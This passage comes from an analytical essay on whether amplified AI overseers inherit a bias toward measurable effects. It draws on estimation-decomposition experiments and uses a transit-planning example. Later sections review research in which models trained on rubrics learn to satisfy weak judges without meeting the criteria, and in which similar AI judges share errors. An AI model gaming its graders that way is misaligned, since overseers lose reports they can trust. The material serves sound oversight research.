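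The researchers averaged each group's guesses before comparing them with the truth. Averaging cancels much of the random scatter, so an error as large as 99.3 must come mostly from a bias the guessers shared.

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran an experiment in which 280 people, recruited through advertisements in a student newspaper, made 1,078 estimates on ten new problems. They randomly assigned people to estimate directly or in parts. The table shows the typical error ratio for each problem.

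| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct guess | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
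| Athletic shoes made per year, in pairs | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Men's pants made per year, in pairs | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Working in parts gave better estimates for five of the six large quantities, although only three of these gains were statistically significant on their own. It gave worse estimates for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong reported a gain of about 20-fold on the large quantities and a 458% increase in error on the small ones. They calculated both figures by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios is the more natural comparison, and it gives a median improvement of about fourfold on the large quantities and a median error about 1.5 times as large on the small ones.

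Estimating in parts failed for the number of Argentine immigrants partly because people had to start from the population of the United States, and their median estimate of it was off by a factor of nearly two. They also disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so multiplying the parts widened the disagreement. With *TV Guide*, too, people were no better at estimating the parts than the circulation itself. An overseer could look up the population, and MacGregor and Armstrong pointed out that anyone with a practical problem would do the same.

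Even when decomposition helped, it did more to prevent very large errors than to produce precise answers. Over all ten problems, 10.9% of the direct guesses came within 10% of the truth, compared with 9.0% of the estimates in parts. If two transit designs differ by 10% in how many people they would serve, this kind of improvement won't help a city tell which one is better.

People who estimated in parts were also less confident and rated their knowledge of the topics lower. They expected 32.6% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, while those who guessed directly expected 38.9%. Estimating in parts therefore made people somewhat less overconfident, but both groups were still far too sure of their answers.

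### When the parts beat the whole

A little algebra explains most of this pattern. Suppose the quantity Q is the product of three factors, Q = A × B × C. The *log error* of an estimate is the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 0.69 for one twice too high, and −0.69 for one twice too low. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log error of the combined estimate is a + b + c, where a, b and c are the log errors of the three factors. If d is the log error of a direct guess, and neither method is biased on average, estimating in parts is more accurate when

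Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(c) + 2[Cov(a,b) + Cov(a,c) + Cov(b,c)] < Var(d).

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two errors tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose each factor has a typical log error (a standard deviation) of 0.5, so that people are usually off by a factor of about 1.6, and a direct guess has one of 1.5, or a factor of about 4.5. The result depends on how strongly the factors' errors are correlated:

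| Correlation between each pair of errors | Calculation | Typical log error of the product | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √(3 × 0.25) | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | √(3 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.8 × 0.25) | 1.40 | 4.0 |
| 1 | √(3 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.25) | 1.50 | 4.5 |

If the errors in the parts are independent, dividing the question nearly halves the factor by which an estimate is typically off. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, most of that advantage is gone, even though each part is still much easier to estimate than the whole. If a direct guess had a log error of only 1.0, dividing the question would help only at correlations below about 0.17. Decomposition can therefore do harm when people already have a fair idea of the answer.

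In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplicative decomposition is especially sensitive to correlated errors. In a forecast of transit ridership, for example, a planner who is too hopeful about a new line may overestimate the city's growth, the share of residents who will take the train, and the number of trips each will make. MacGregor advises forecasters to divide an estimate only if they can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the total, and to combine several estimates, preferably from different decompositions.

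Biases also compound when estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and asking a thousand people with the same bias won't reduce the error. However, splitting a question into parts can remove a bias that affects only guesses about the whole, which seems to have happened with car accidents. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, and the true number was 16 times the top of that range, so people's intuition about such large numbers was biased low.

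The middle half of the estimates in parts ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million, a range that contains the true value of 24.1 million. (This is hard to reconcile with the typical error ratio of 1.86. A quarter of the estimates were at least 20 times too low, which alone would push the ratio above 2, so one of the published figures must be wrong. The parts come out well ahead either way.)

MacGregor and Armstrong recommended a test that doesn't require the right answer, which makes it attractive for outcomes that no one can measure. If people think they know little about a quantity and expect it to be very large, one compares how widely direct guesses and estimates in parts vary, and uses the direct guesses if they vary less. For car accidents, this test leads to the wrong method, because the direct guesses varied less when nearly everyone had guessed far too low. Close agreement among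 copies of a model could be just as misleading.

Intuition also fails for quantities that grow by repeated multiplication, as many long-run effects do. Armstrong asked 20 business students to predict how thick a sheet of paper would be after 40 folds. Thirteen predicted less than a foot, and none predicted more than 2,000 miles. A sheet a tenth of a millimeter thick would reach about 110,000 kilometers, or nearly 70,000 miles. Anyone can work this out one fold at a time, because each fold exactly doubles the thickness. Forecasters seldom know the growth factor so exactly. A forecaster who used 1.9 instead of 2 would be only 5% too low after one step, but would reach about an eighth of the correct figure after 40, because the same error recurs at every step.

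### Probabilities in parts

Many questions about the future ask how likely something is, and estimating a probability in parts works differently. One can divide the question by first considering another event. Let A be the event that a new rail line covers its running costs in 2040, and B the event that the city builds the housing it has planned near the stations. Then

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

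If the three estimates are P(B) = 0.5, P(A given B) = 0.6 and P(A given not B) = 0.2, then P(A) = 0.4.

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* works out how the random error of such an answer depends on its components, and compares it with the error of a direct judgment. A rough version of the calculation is enough here. If each of the three estimates is typically off by 0.1, independently of the others, the answer is typically off by about

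√(0.5² × 0.1² + 0.5² × 0.1² + 0.4² × 0.1²) ≈ 0.08.

The first two terms come from the two conditional probabilities. The third comes from P(B), whose error matters more when the conditional probabilities are further apart. If a direct judgment is also off by 0.1, dividing the question removes about a fifth of the error. Almost all of this gain disappears if B is nearly certain. With P(B) = 0.9, the answer depends almost entirely on one conditional probability, and its typical error is again close to 0.10.

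*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general knowledge questions. Judgments made by conditioning on a related event were more consistent when the students answered the questionnaire again. They were also more accurate on a quadratic score, which penalizes the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. The questions concerned settled facts, so the result is about recall and inference more than forecasting.

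For distant outcomes, a forecaster can extend the division into a tree, with near-term events at the top and the distant outcome at the bottom. The city will know within a few years whether it has built the housing, and its forecast for the line will then move from 40% to 60% if it has or 20% if it hasn't. An event that would hardly move the forecast isn't worth including. The tree therefore shows which events to watch for, and people can score the forecasts of the early ones. But the 60% will still be an untested judgment about 2040 even after the housing is built.

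### Listing the ways something can happen

One can also divide an event into the different ways it could happen and add up their probabilities. People usually judge death from "a traffic accident, a drowning or any other accident" to be more likely than death from "an accident", although the two are the same event. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by holding that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Spelling out, or *unpacking*, an event raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

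Doctors also give a group of possibilities a higher total probability when some of them are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" totalled 69%, and the average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

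The two figures for gastroenteritis are close to a third and a sixth, the shares it would get if the doctors had divided 100% equally among three categories and then among six. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a systematic bias toward an even split over whatever categories a questionnaire lists. This bias can't be the whole explanation here, since an even split would have given "none of the above" a third on the short list, and the doctors gave it half.

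Another of the medical experiments closely resembles a tree of component judgments. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and had each one judge a single possible outcome:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
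| He survives for more than ten years | 69% |

Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the averages add up to 164%. Each doctor focused on the outcome in the question and gave too little weight to the rest. The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Some medical students judged how likely the man was to survive his hospital stay, and others judged how likely he was to die during it. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

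An overseer who collects all four answers can see that they add up to more than 100% and scale them down. That would put survival beyond ten years at 42%. The rescaled answers are consistent but may still be wrong, because the doctors may have exaggerated some outcomes more than others. Rescaling also works only if the overseer has asked about every possibility. An overseer who asks ten copies of a model about ten separate ways a rail line could fail, and adds up their answers, has no total to check them against.

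The wording of a list can also change a decision. In the same study, 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache and said whether they would order a brain scan. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% ordered the scan. When it also mentioned four others, such as bleeding around the brain, 32% did. An overseer comparing two transit designs could go wrong in the same way by listing five specific risks for design A and only "possible problems" for design B. Redelmeier and colleagues recommended comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail.

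Longer lists can remind people of real possibilities, so the doctors who saw the longer list may have been closer to the truth. The experiments suggest that people give too little weight to whatever they haven't spelled out, which for a distant outcome includes consequences that nobody has thought of.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can divide an event into steps that all have to happen and multiply their probabilities. This helps because a detailed story can seem convincing even though each added detail makes it less probable. If a plan needs ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the whole plan has only about a 35% chance.

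But the result is very sensitive to the individual judgments. Lowering each of the ten probabilities from 90% to 80% reduces the answer from 35% to 11%. A forecaster who never gives any step more than 90% will make any long enough chain look nearly impossible, even if some of the steps are practically certain.

A more common mistake may be to estimate each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose a new line needs six things to go well, including funding, permits and cooperation from the suburbs, and each has a 60% chance when considered alone. Multiplying gives 0.6⁶, or about 5%. But a city that has secured the funding probably has a strong government, which makes the later steps more likely. If the conditional probabilities are 60%, 80% and 90% for each of the other four, the answer is 31%. Component judges who each see one step are especially likely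 to make this mistake unless H tells them what to assume about the others.

A single chain also covers only one route to the outcome. A line that fails to get national money might be paid for by a local tax, and the forecaster has to add the probability of that route.

These errors tend to make the product too low, whereas adding up a list of ways tends to make the sum too high. H can therefore raise or lower a verdict just by choosing how to divide the question, so it is sensible to divide it in several ways. If one set of judges estimates how likely the plan is to succeed and another how likely it is to fail, the two answers should add up to 100%, and a large discrepancy is a sign that the division is affecting the result. MacGregor and Lichtenstein found in 1991 that people who had made two different estimates of the same quantity tended to settle on a value in between. That is reasonable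 if the two errors are independent or go in opposite directions, but it does not explain why the estimates differed.

### From almanacs to consequences

Judging a policy's effects in thirty years resembles the almanac questions on which decomposition helped most. Long-run effects are often very large numbers in unfamiliar units, such as passenger-hours saved over a century, and people have no useful intuition about them. Some of the parts are much easier to estimate. For example, an overseer can look up a city's current population instead of guessing.

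In other ways the almanac problems are much easier, because almost all their decompositions are correct by definition. For example, the number of smokers is the population times the share of people who smoke. These decompositions are faithful, in the sense used earlier, so only the component estimates can be wrong. No such formula gives the social consequences of a rail line. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how errors in the parts combine, but almost no evidence about whether someone has found the right parts.

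The parts of a distant outcome usually lie in the future too. In an almanac problem, people can use what they know from daily life to estimate the share of families that currently own cameras, but the share of residents who will take the train in 2055 may be no easier to judge than the total number of passengers. Errors in estimating the parts are also likely to be correlated, because a recession or a new kind of transport would change population, fares and travel habits together.

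Armstrong and colleagues cited one study in which the outcome lay in the future. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn found that decomposition predicted how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live better than overall judgments did. This is closer to what an overseer needs, but medicine has records of earlier patients, which can show how much each sign of the disease matters. For slow changes in world affairs, *Long range subjective probability* describes forecasts about national borders and nuclear weapons that experts made in 1988 and 1997 and researchers could not fully score until 2022.

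Armstrong's review also covers *bootstrapping*, which bears on how to combine the parts. In this field, the term means turning a judge's forecasts into an explicit rule, often by fitting a formula to past judgments. The rule was almost always more accurate than the judge, though the gains were small. This gives some support to the hope that a model trained on H's judgments will smooth out H's random mistakes, though not the ones H makes every time.

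The second concerns outcomes that depend on how several parties react to one another. In seven real situations, people who gave their opinion predicted the outcome correctly in 20% of 121 attempts. When people acted out the parts of those involved, the role-playing produced the correct outcome in 70% of 189 attempts. Role-playing also divides a problem among people, but they respond to one another, and no formula combines their answers. Although seven situations are few, the result suggests that an overseer judging what a rail line would do to a district might do better to have copies of a model act as tenants, landlords and shopkeepers over several simulated years than to ask each copy for a number and add up the answers.

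## Whether many judgments together inherit a bias toward the measurable

If an overseer has copies of a model act as tenants, landlords and shopkeepers, they are still copies of one model. Suppose that model underrates what people lose when their neighbors move away. Every simulated tenant will then complain too little about it, and simulating a thousand more tenants won't help. *Measurability bias* is the tendency to give too much weight to what people can observe or check and too little to what they can't. The argument that an amplified overseer will inherit this bias from its components has four premises:

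1. Each component judgment favors what its judge can check.
2. The judges err in the same direction.
3. Combining their judgments doesn't remove an error they share.
4. Training then optimizes for the combined judgment, including the error.

Components will probably favor what they can check, because each has little time and sees only part of the material. A planning document can support the claim that construction will displace 40 households. The claim that people on a certain street will stop looking after one another's children is much harder to support, even if it is true and matters more. A careful judge who reports only what the evidence supports will therefore include the displacement but omit the loss of shared childcare.

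However, component judgments need not err toward the measurable. A resident's moving testimony can sway a judge more than a table of rents, and the judge may then give too much weight to something nobody can measure. The inheritance argument holds only if errors toward the measurable are more common than errors in the other direction. That seems plausible to me only as a default assumption, and the experiments on decomposition did not measure it.

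### What averaging removes

Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity and H averages their answers. Each answer is the truth plus a bias b that all the judges share, plus an individual error. The individual errors average zero and have a standard deviation of s, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The mean squared error of the average is then

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Averaging leaves b unchanged, which gives the first term. The variance of the average adds up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², and divides the total by n². This simplifies to the second term. Only the part that contains (1 − r)/n shrinks as H adds judges. With s = 1, the errors are:

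| Number of judges | r = 0, b = 0 | r = 0.3, b = 0 | r = 0.3, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A hundred judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are only slightly better than three independent judges, even if they have no bias. A bias that is the same on every question is in one way easier to deal with than correlated errors, because H could estimate it on questions with known answers and subtract it. Correlated errors vary from question to question, so no single correction removes them.

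A shared bias also matters less when H is comparing two options, because it does damage only when the options differ in their unmeasured effects. Suppose design A saves travel time worth 100 points but does 30 points of harm to the neighborhood, while design B saves time worth 80 and does no harm. B is better by 80 to 70, but if every judge counts only half of the harm, A wins by 85 to 80. If both designs did 30 points of harm, the same mistake would leave the ranking unchanged.

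The formula also understates a tree's error, because a tree mostly adds up answers to different questions instead of averaging answers to the same one. If H adds ten estimates of social harm and each is 3 points too low, the total is 30 points too low.

### How alike AI judges are

For AI judges, r is partly an empirical matter. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

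k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models agree, in this sense, when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, then k = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When both models are equally accurate, k equals the correlation between their mistakes. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence.

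They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%. Using a different model as judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

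Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Better models can still make better judges. If s falls from 1 to 0.5 while r rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the error of a single judge falls from 1 to 0.25, and that of a hundred judges from 0.31 to about 0.15. But using a hundred judges instead of one then removes less than half of the error, compared with more than two thirds before.

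This is good evidence that AI judges err together, at least on multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show that they err toward the measurable, since every exam question had a known answer. The study is also correlational, and the models in it are now old.

### Neighborhood ties in the transit tree

Suppose design A puts a fast surface line along a street where people have known one another for decades, and design B routes the line around that street. Under design A, residents must walk five minutes to a crossing. Over several years they visit one another less, and fewer help when someone falls ill. An amplified overseer could miss this effect at any of four points.

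H may never ask about it. The 2018 sketch has only one line about social consequences. A copy of X that receives this line will probably divide it into things that have names and data, such as displaced households, closed shops and noise. Ties between neighbors might then appear only as the number of households that have to move, which is zero under design A.

Even if H asks what people do for one another, the component that answers needs evidence. It might receive a census table, a noise map and a survey in which 400 residents rated their satisfaction, while the only evidence of what people do for one another is in passing remarks scattered through the minutes of dozens of public meetings. A judge who sees only an excerpt can mistake such scattered evidence for no evidence, as with the film reviews in Ought's study. The component may then honestly report that it found no clear sign of a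 significant effect.

The effect can also lose its weight when H combines the answers. Suppose a component estimates the harm at $30 million, give or take $20 million. H also knows that comparable lines have cost their neighborhoods about $20 million, give or take $10 million. The standard way to combine two such figures is to weight each by the inverse square of its uncertainty:

(20/10² + 30/20²) / (1/10² + 1/20²) = 22.

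The component's estimate is so uncertain that it rightly gets little weight. But if H starts from "no effect" instead of $20 million, with the same confidence, the formula gives $6 million. H discounts the uncertain estimate correctly in both cases, so the bias comes from treating an effect as zero until someone proves otherwise.

Distillation may then preserve the error. If the trainers record only a verdict or a score, the training data loses any caveat about ties between neighbors. X answers H's subquestions in the next round, so if X has learned to treat such ties as minor, it will describe them to H as minor. Several levels of the tree can make this worse. If each of five levels passes on 80% of the weight it receives for the effect, only about a third of the weight the effect deserves reaches the top (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Distillation also preserves good habits. If H reliably asks about ties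 between neighbors and takes the answers seriously, X can learn to do the same.

### A company run entirely by A/B tests

In 2020 Christiano described an extreme case, a company run entirely by A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of customers and keeps the one that scores better on some metric. He expected such a company to use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain and its other infrastructure would break down. It would exhaust its customers' goodwill, make no progress in research, become unable to hire and get into trouble with regulators.

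Each test could be valid, and someone who reviewed them one by one would find nothing wrong. Suppose the company makes 200 changes, and each raises sales by 0.5% and lowers customers' trust by 0.4%, a drop too small for anyone to notice. Sales end up at 2.7 times their original level (1.005²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7), and trust falls to 45% of what it was (0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45).

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a general model of this problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020. In the model, the world has several good features, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The proxy counts only some of these features. As an optimizer approaches the highest possible proxy score, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible value, because the optimizer could raise the score by moving any resources left in an omitted feature to a counted one.

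This alone doesn't prove that optimizing a proxy does harm. In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, so the total value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for people who began with 3 of each, but a small gain for those who began with 2 of each. Neth points out that much depends on how low the omitted features can fall.

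An overseer is more likely to give beauty too little weight than none. In the same example, the results of maximizing x + wy for different weights w are:

| Weight on beauty (w) | Happiness | Beauty | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on beauty loses less than 3% of the value, while omitting beauty loses 36%. The optimizer here can adjust both quantities smoothly, and each extra unit of happiness is harder to produce than the last. Under these conditions, asking about beauty at all matters much more than H getting its weight exactly right. But when a city has to choose between two fixed designs, a wrong weight can reverse the decision, as it did when the judges counted half of the neighborhood's loss.

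An amplified overseer also has an advantage over the company in Christiano's example. The company can act only on test results, while H can ask an engineer whether the code is getting worse and act on the answer.

### What a careful overseer can do

The inheritance argument is weakest where it depends on H merely adding up the answers, because H can also try to find the bias and correct it.

One way to correct for this bias is to ask what the metrics leave out. H might ask X what objections a resident would raise to design A that the ridership, cost and noise figures don't cover. A model that has read many accounts of roads and railways cutting through neighborhoods would very likely mention ties between neighbors. This is probably the easiest correction, and it may catch most of the familiar omissions. But it relies on someone having noticed a similar harm before, or on X being able to work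 it out, so it is least likely to catch harms that nobody has recorded.

H can also give some components the sole task of looking for unmeasured harms. One copy of X could read the minutes of every public meeting for signs of how neighbors depend on one another, without seeing the ridership forecast. Because no impressive number can influence its judgment, this copy may be less biased than a single expert who reads the whole file. Dividing the work this way could reduce measurability bias instead of passing it on.

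However, the component can find a harm only if it left some trace, and H must be able to tell real harms from invented ones. A component told to find hidden harms will report some in any design. Ought's study rejected more than half of the true claims because it let a single judge with strong doubts reject a claim. H can reduce this problem by ordering the same search for both designs and comparing the results.

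Copies of X can also audit the weights by recomputing the verdict with different ones and reporting which weights decide it. If doubling the neighborhood's loss would reverse the verdict, H knows to examine that loss more carefully. This takes little more than arithmetic, but it can't reveal an effect that the tree omits. To decide which weight is right, H also needs a standard outside the tree, such as the considered opinion of people who have lived beside a similar line.

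Finally, H can use judges that differ in their training, instructions or evidence. This lowers r if the judges also make different mistakes. The results of Goel and colleagues suggest that choosing models from different companies may not be enough to ensure this.

These replies show that the bias is not inevitable. Even a tree that inherits the bias in full may judge no worse than a city official who reads a ten-page summary, since the official will probably favor the same figures. Training a model on the tree's approval is the greater danger, because the model then searches for plans that exploit whatever the tree overlooks.

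### Grading against a list of criteria

Developers now grade and train many language models with *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria that a judge, usually another model, checks one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, argues that dividing quality into criteria makes it feasible to check work that has no automatic test of correctness. Grading with a rubric is close to what H does in iterated amplification, although the criteria are usually fixed in advance and a formula often combines the answers.

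*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used such rubrics to test whether AI systems could reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The rubrics, developed with one author of each paper, divide the task into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert can check each one in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 requirements. A judge marks each of these as met or not met, and the score for a larger requirement is the weighted average of the scores for its parts. The method assumes that a requirement is met whenever all its parts are, which is a form of faithful decomposition. The best-value judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed fairly well with human graders (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Grading an attempt with o3-mini cost about $66, while a human expert needed tens of hours.

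Starace and colleagues note that replicating a paper means, by definition, matching its results. Yet only 566 of the requirements, fewer than 7%, concern whether the results match. The others concern whether the code looks correct or whether an experiment ran, so that systems can earn partial credit. The weights don't follow these counts, so the scores need not be tilted to the same degree. A version of the test that grades only the code, without running it, cuts grading costs by about 85%. OpenAI's model o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one, and the two scores correlated only weakly.

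Dropping the expensive checks therefore made the same model look much better. This resembles measurability bias but doesn't test whether a tree inherits it from its components. Starace and colleagues chose to drop the checks and said that the cheaper test was less robust. Although the systems never saw the rubrics and nobody trained them to score well, the researchers could not rule out loopholes in such a large set of criteria.

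Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Rubrics as Rewards* and trained a model to satisfy rubrics. A stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually based on a reference answer. The researchers tested the medical model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one comparison on 1,000 of these conversations, the model trained with rubrics as the reward scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on a judge's overall ratings.

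Their results partly support the hope that H can correct a bad formula, since they show that a list of criteria can improve a judgment without replacing it. The best method overall gave a judge the whole list of criteria and let it assign a single rating, instead of adding up fixed weights. Small judge models also agreed better with physicians' preferences when given a rubric.

Some of the study's criteria described pitfalls that a good answer should avoid, but removing all of them left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because someone has to anticipate how the model will fail, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

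HealthBench is itself a list of criteria, so a higher score on it can't reveal a decline in something that neither it nor the training rubric includes. Scores also improved by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Those questions have known answers, so rubric training improved more than the ability to satisfy rubrics.

### What models learn from the list

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to testing the inheritance argument. They trained models on rubrics for medicine and science and distinguished two kinds of error. A judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important.

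To study mistaken credit, researchers trained one set of models with a weak judge and another with a strong one. Three more capable models, from three companies, then checked the judges' decisions. The models trained with the weak judge increasingly learned to satisfy the judge without satisfying the criteria. At the start of the medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

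The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, read in claims that the answers didn't contain, or accepted answers that were only on roughly the right topic. This supports the premise that judges err in the same direction, but it also shows that better judges remove a large part of the problem.

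The effect of omissions was more striking. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checkers compared answers from before and after training. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When they judged the answers as a whole, without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the holistic ratings changed as follows:

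| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The same three models reached opposite verdicts depending on whether they used the list, so their own preferences can't be the whole explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria. Those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content made up only 8.6%. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. During training, the share of criteria about what to include that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

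One can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but an answer can be misleading or bloated in too many ways to list. This looks very much like a bias toward the measurable that entered through the choice of subquestions, and training then made it worse. If H wrote a similar list for transit plans, X might learn to produce plans that mention every social consequence and handle none of them well.

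Still, the link between the type of criterion and the decline in quality is a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. They trained each model only once, and both verdicts came from language models. They also did not compare the bias of individual judges with the bias of the combined score, which a full test of inheritance would require. The neglected qualities were also not very hard to assess, since any competent reader who looked at the whole answer could tell that it was too long.

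Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. They first reproduced the problem on difficult medical questions, where the score from the weaker judge used in training kept rising to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then declined. They then ignored a random part of each rubric, roughly 30% to 50% of the criteria, at every training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without this change and 16.4 points with it.

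Randomly ignoring some criteria weakened the exploitation but didn't stop it. Both judges used the same criteria in these comparisons, so the gap between them mainly reflects mistakes in applying those criteria and gives little evidence about what the criteria left out. The remedy also can't add a missing criterion, since it only drops existing ones.

Yang and colleagues also found a problem with repeated criteria. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each is independently absent half the time, all three are absent only one time in eight, so the model can usually earn credit for it. They got better results by dropping similar criteria as a group. A transit tree could have the same problem, because speed, delays and waiting times overlap and H may count a fast journey several times. Grouping related questions before weighting them would be a sensible part of any audit.

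*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup that plants known biases in a judge to study how training comes to exploit them. Someone could plant a preference for measurable benefits and see how much of it survives in a tree whose H looks for omissions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins, which is close to the audit that defenders of amplification have in mind. Such a repair requires someone to recognize that a high-scoring answer is bad. A reader can recognize a bloated medical answer in a few minutes, but residents may need years to find out that a rail line has weakened the ties between neighbors.

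## Why a judgment about the distant future remains a prediction

Residents may notice, several years after a new rail line opens, that it has weakened the ties between neighbors. An overseer who compares two designs before construction can only predict that effect, no matter how many copies of X help. Using the word "judge" for both observing and predicting makes this difference easy to miss.

*Observing* an outcome means collecting evidence of it after it has happened, for example by counting passengers in 2056. *Predicting* an outcome means using the evidence that exists now to say how likely each possibility is. *Evaluating* an outcome means deciding how good or bad it is. People can evaluate an outcome they have observed, one they expect or one they have made up. The council that knew exactly what its two bus routes would do only had to evaluate the outcomes.

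An overseer who scores a plan today has to predict its results and evaluate them at the same time. Suppose a line has a 60% chance of a result worth 100 points and a 40% chance of one worth −50. Its score should be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40. In 2056 the city will observe a result worth either 100 or −50, not 40. Even if the result is worth −50, the overseer may have judged as well as anyone could.

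### The ceiling

Let Y be the outcome, expressed as a single number, and let I be all the information that anyone in the tree can reach now, including whatever the copies of X learned in training. The tree's verdict is then some function f of I. Its average squared error has two parts:

E[(Y − f(I))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | I])²] + E[(E[Y | I] − f(I))²].

The expectation E[Y | I] is the average outcome over all the futures that fit the information I, weighted by their probabilities. The first term on the right is the variance that remains after every correct conclusion has been drawn from I. It doesn't contain f, so dividing the question differently or adding more copies can't change it. Amplification can shrink only the second term, which measures the gap between the verdict and the best forecast that the information allows.

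If all present information explains 36% of the variance in outcomes, even perfect amplification leaves 64% unexplained. The typical error is the square root of the unexplained variance, so it is still 80% of what it would be for someone who knew only how such plans do on average. The table shows what this means for a choice between two plans whose outcomes are independent, normally distributed and equally hard to predict.

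| Variance that I explains | Typical error that remains | How often the plan with the better forecast is really better |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 98% | 56% |
| 16% | 92% | 63% |
| 36% | 80% | 70% |
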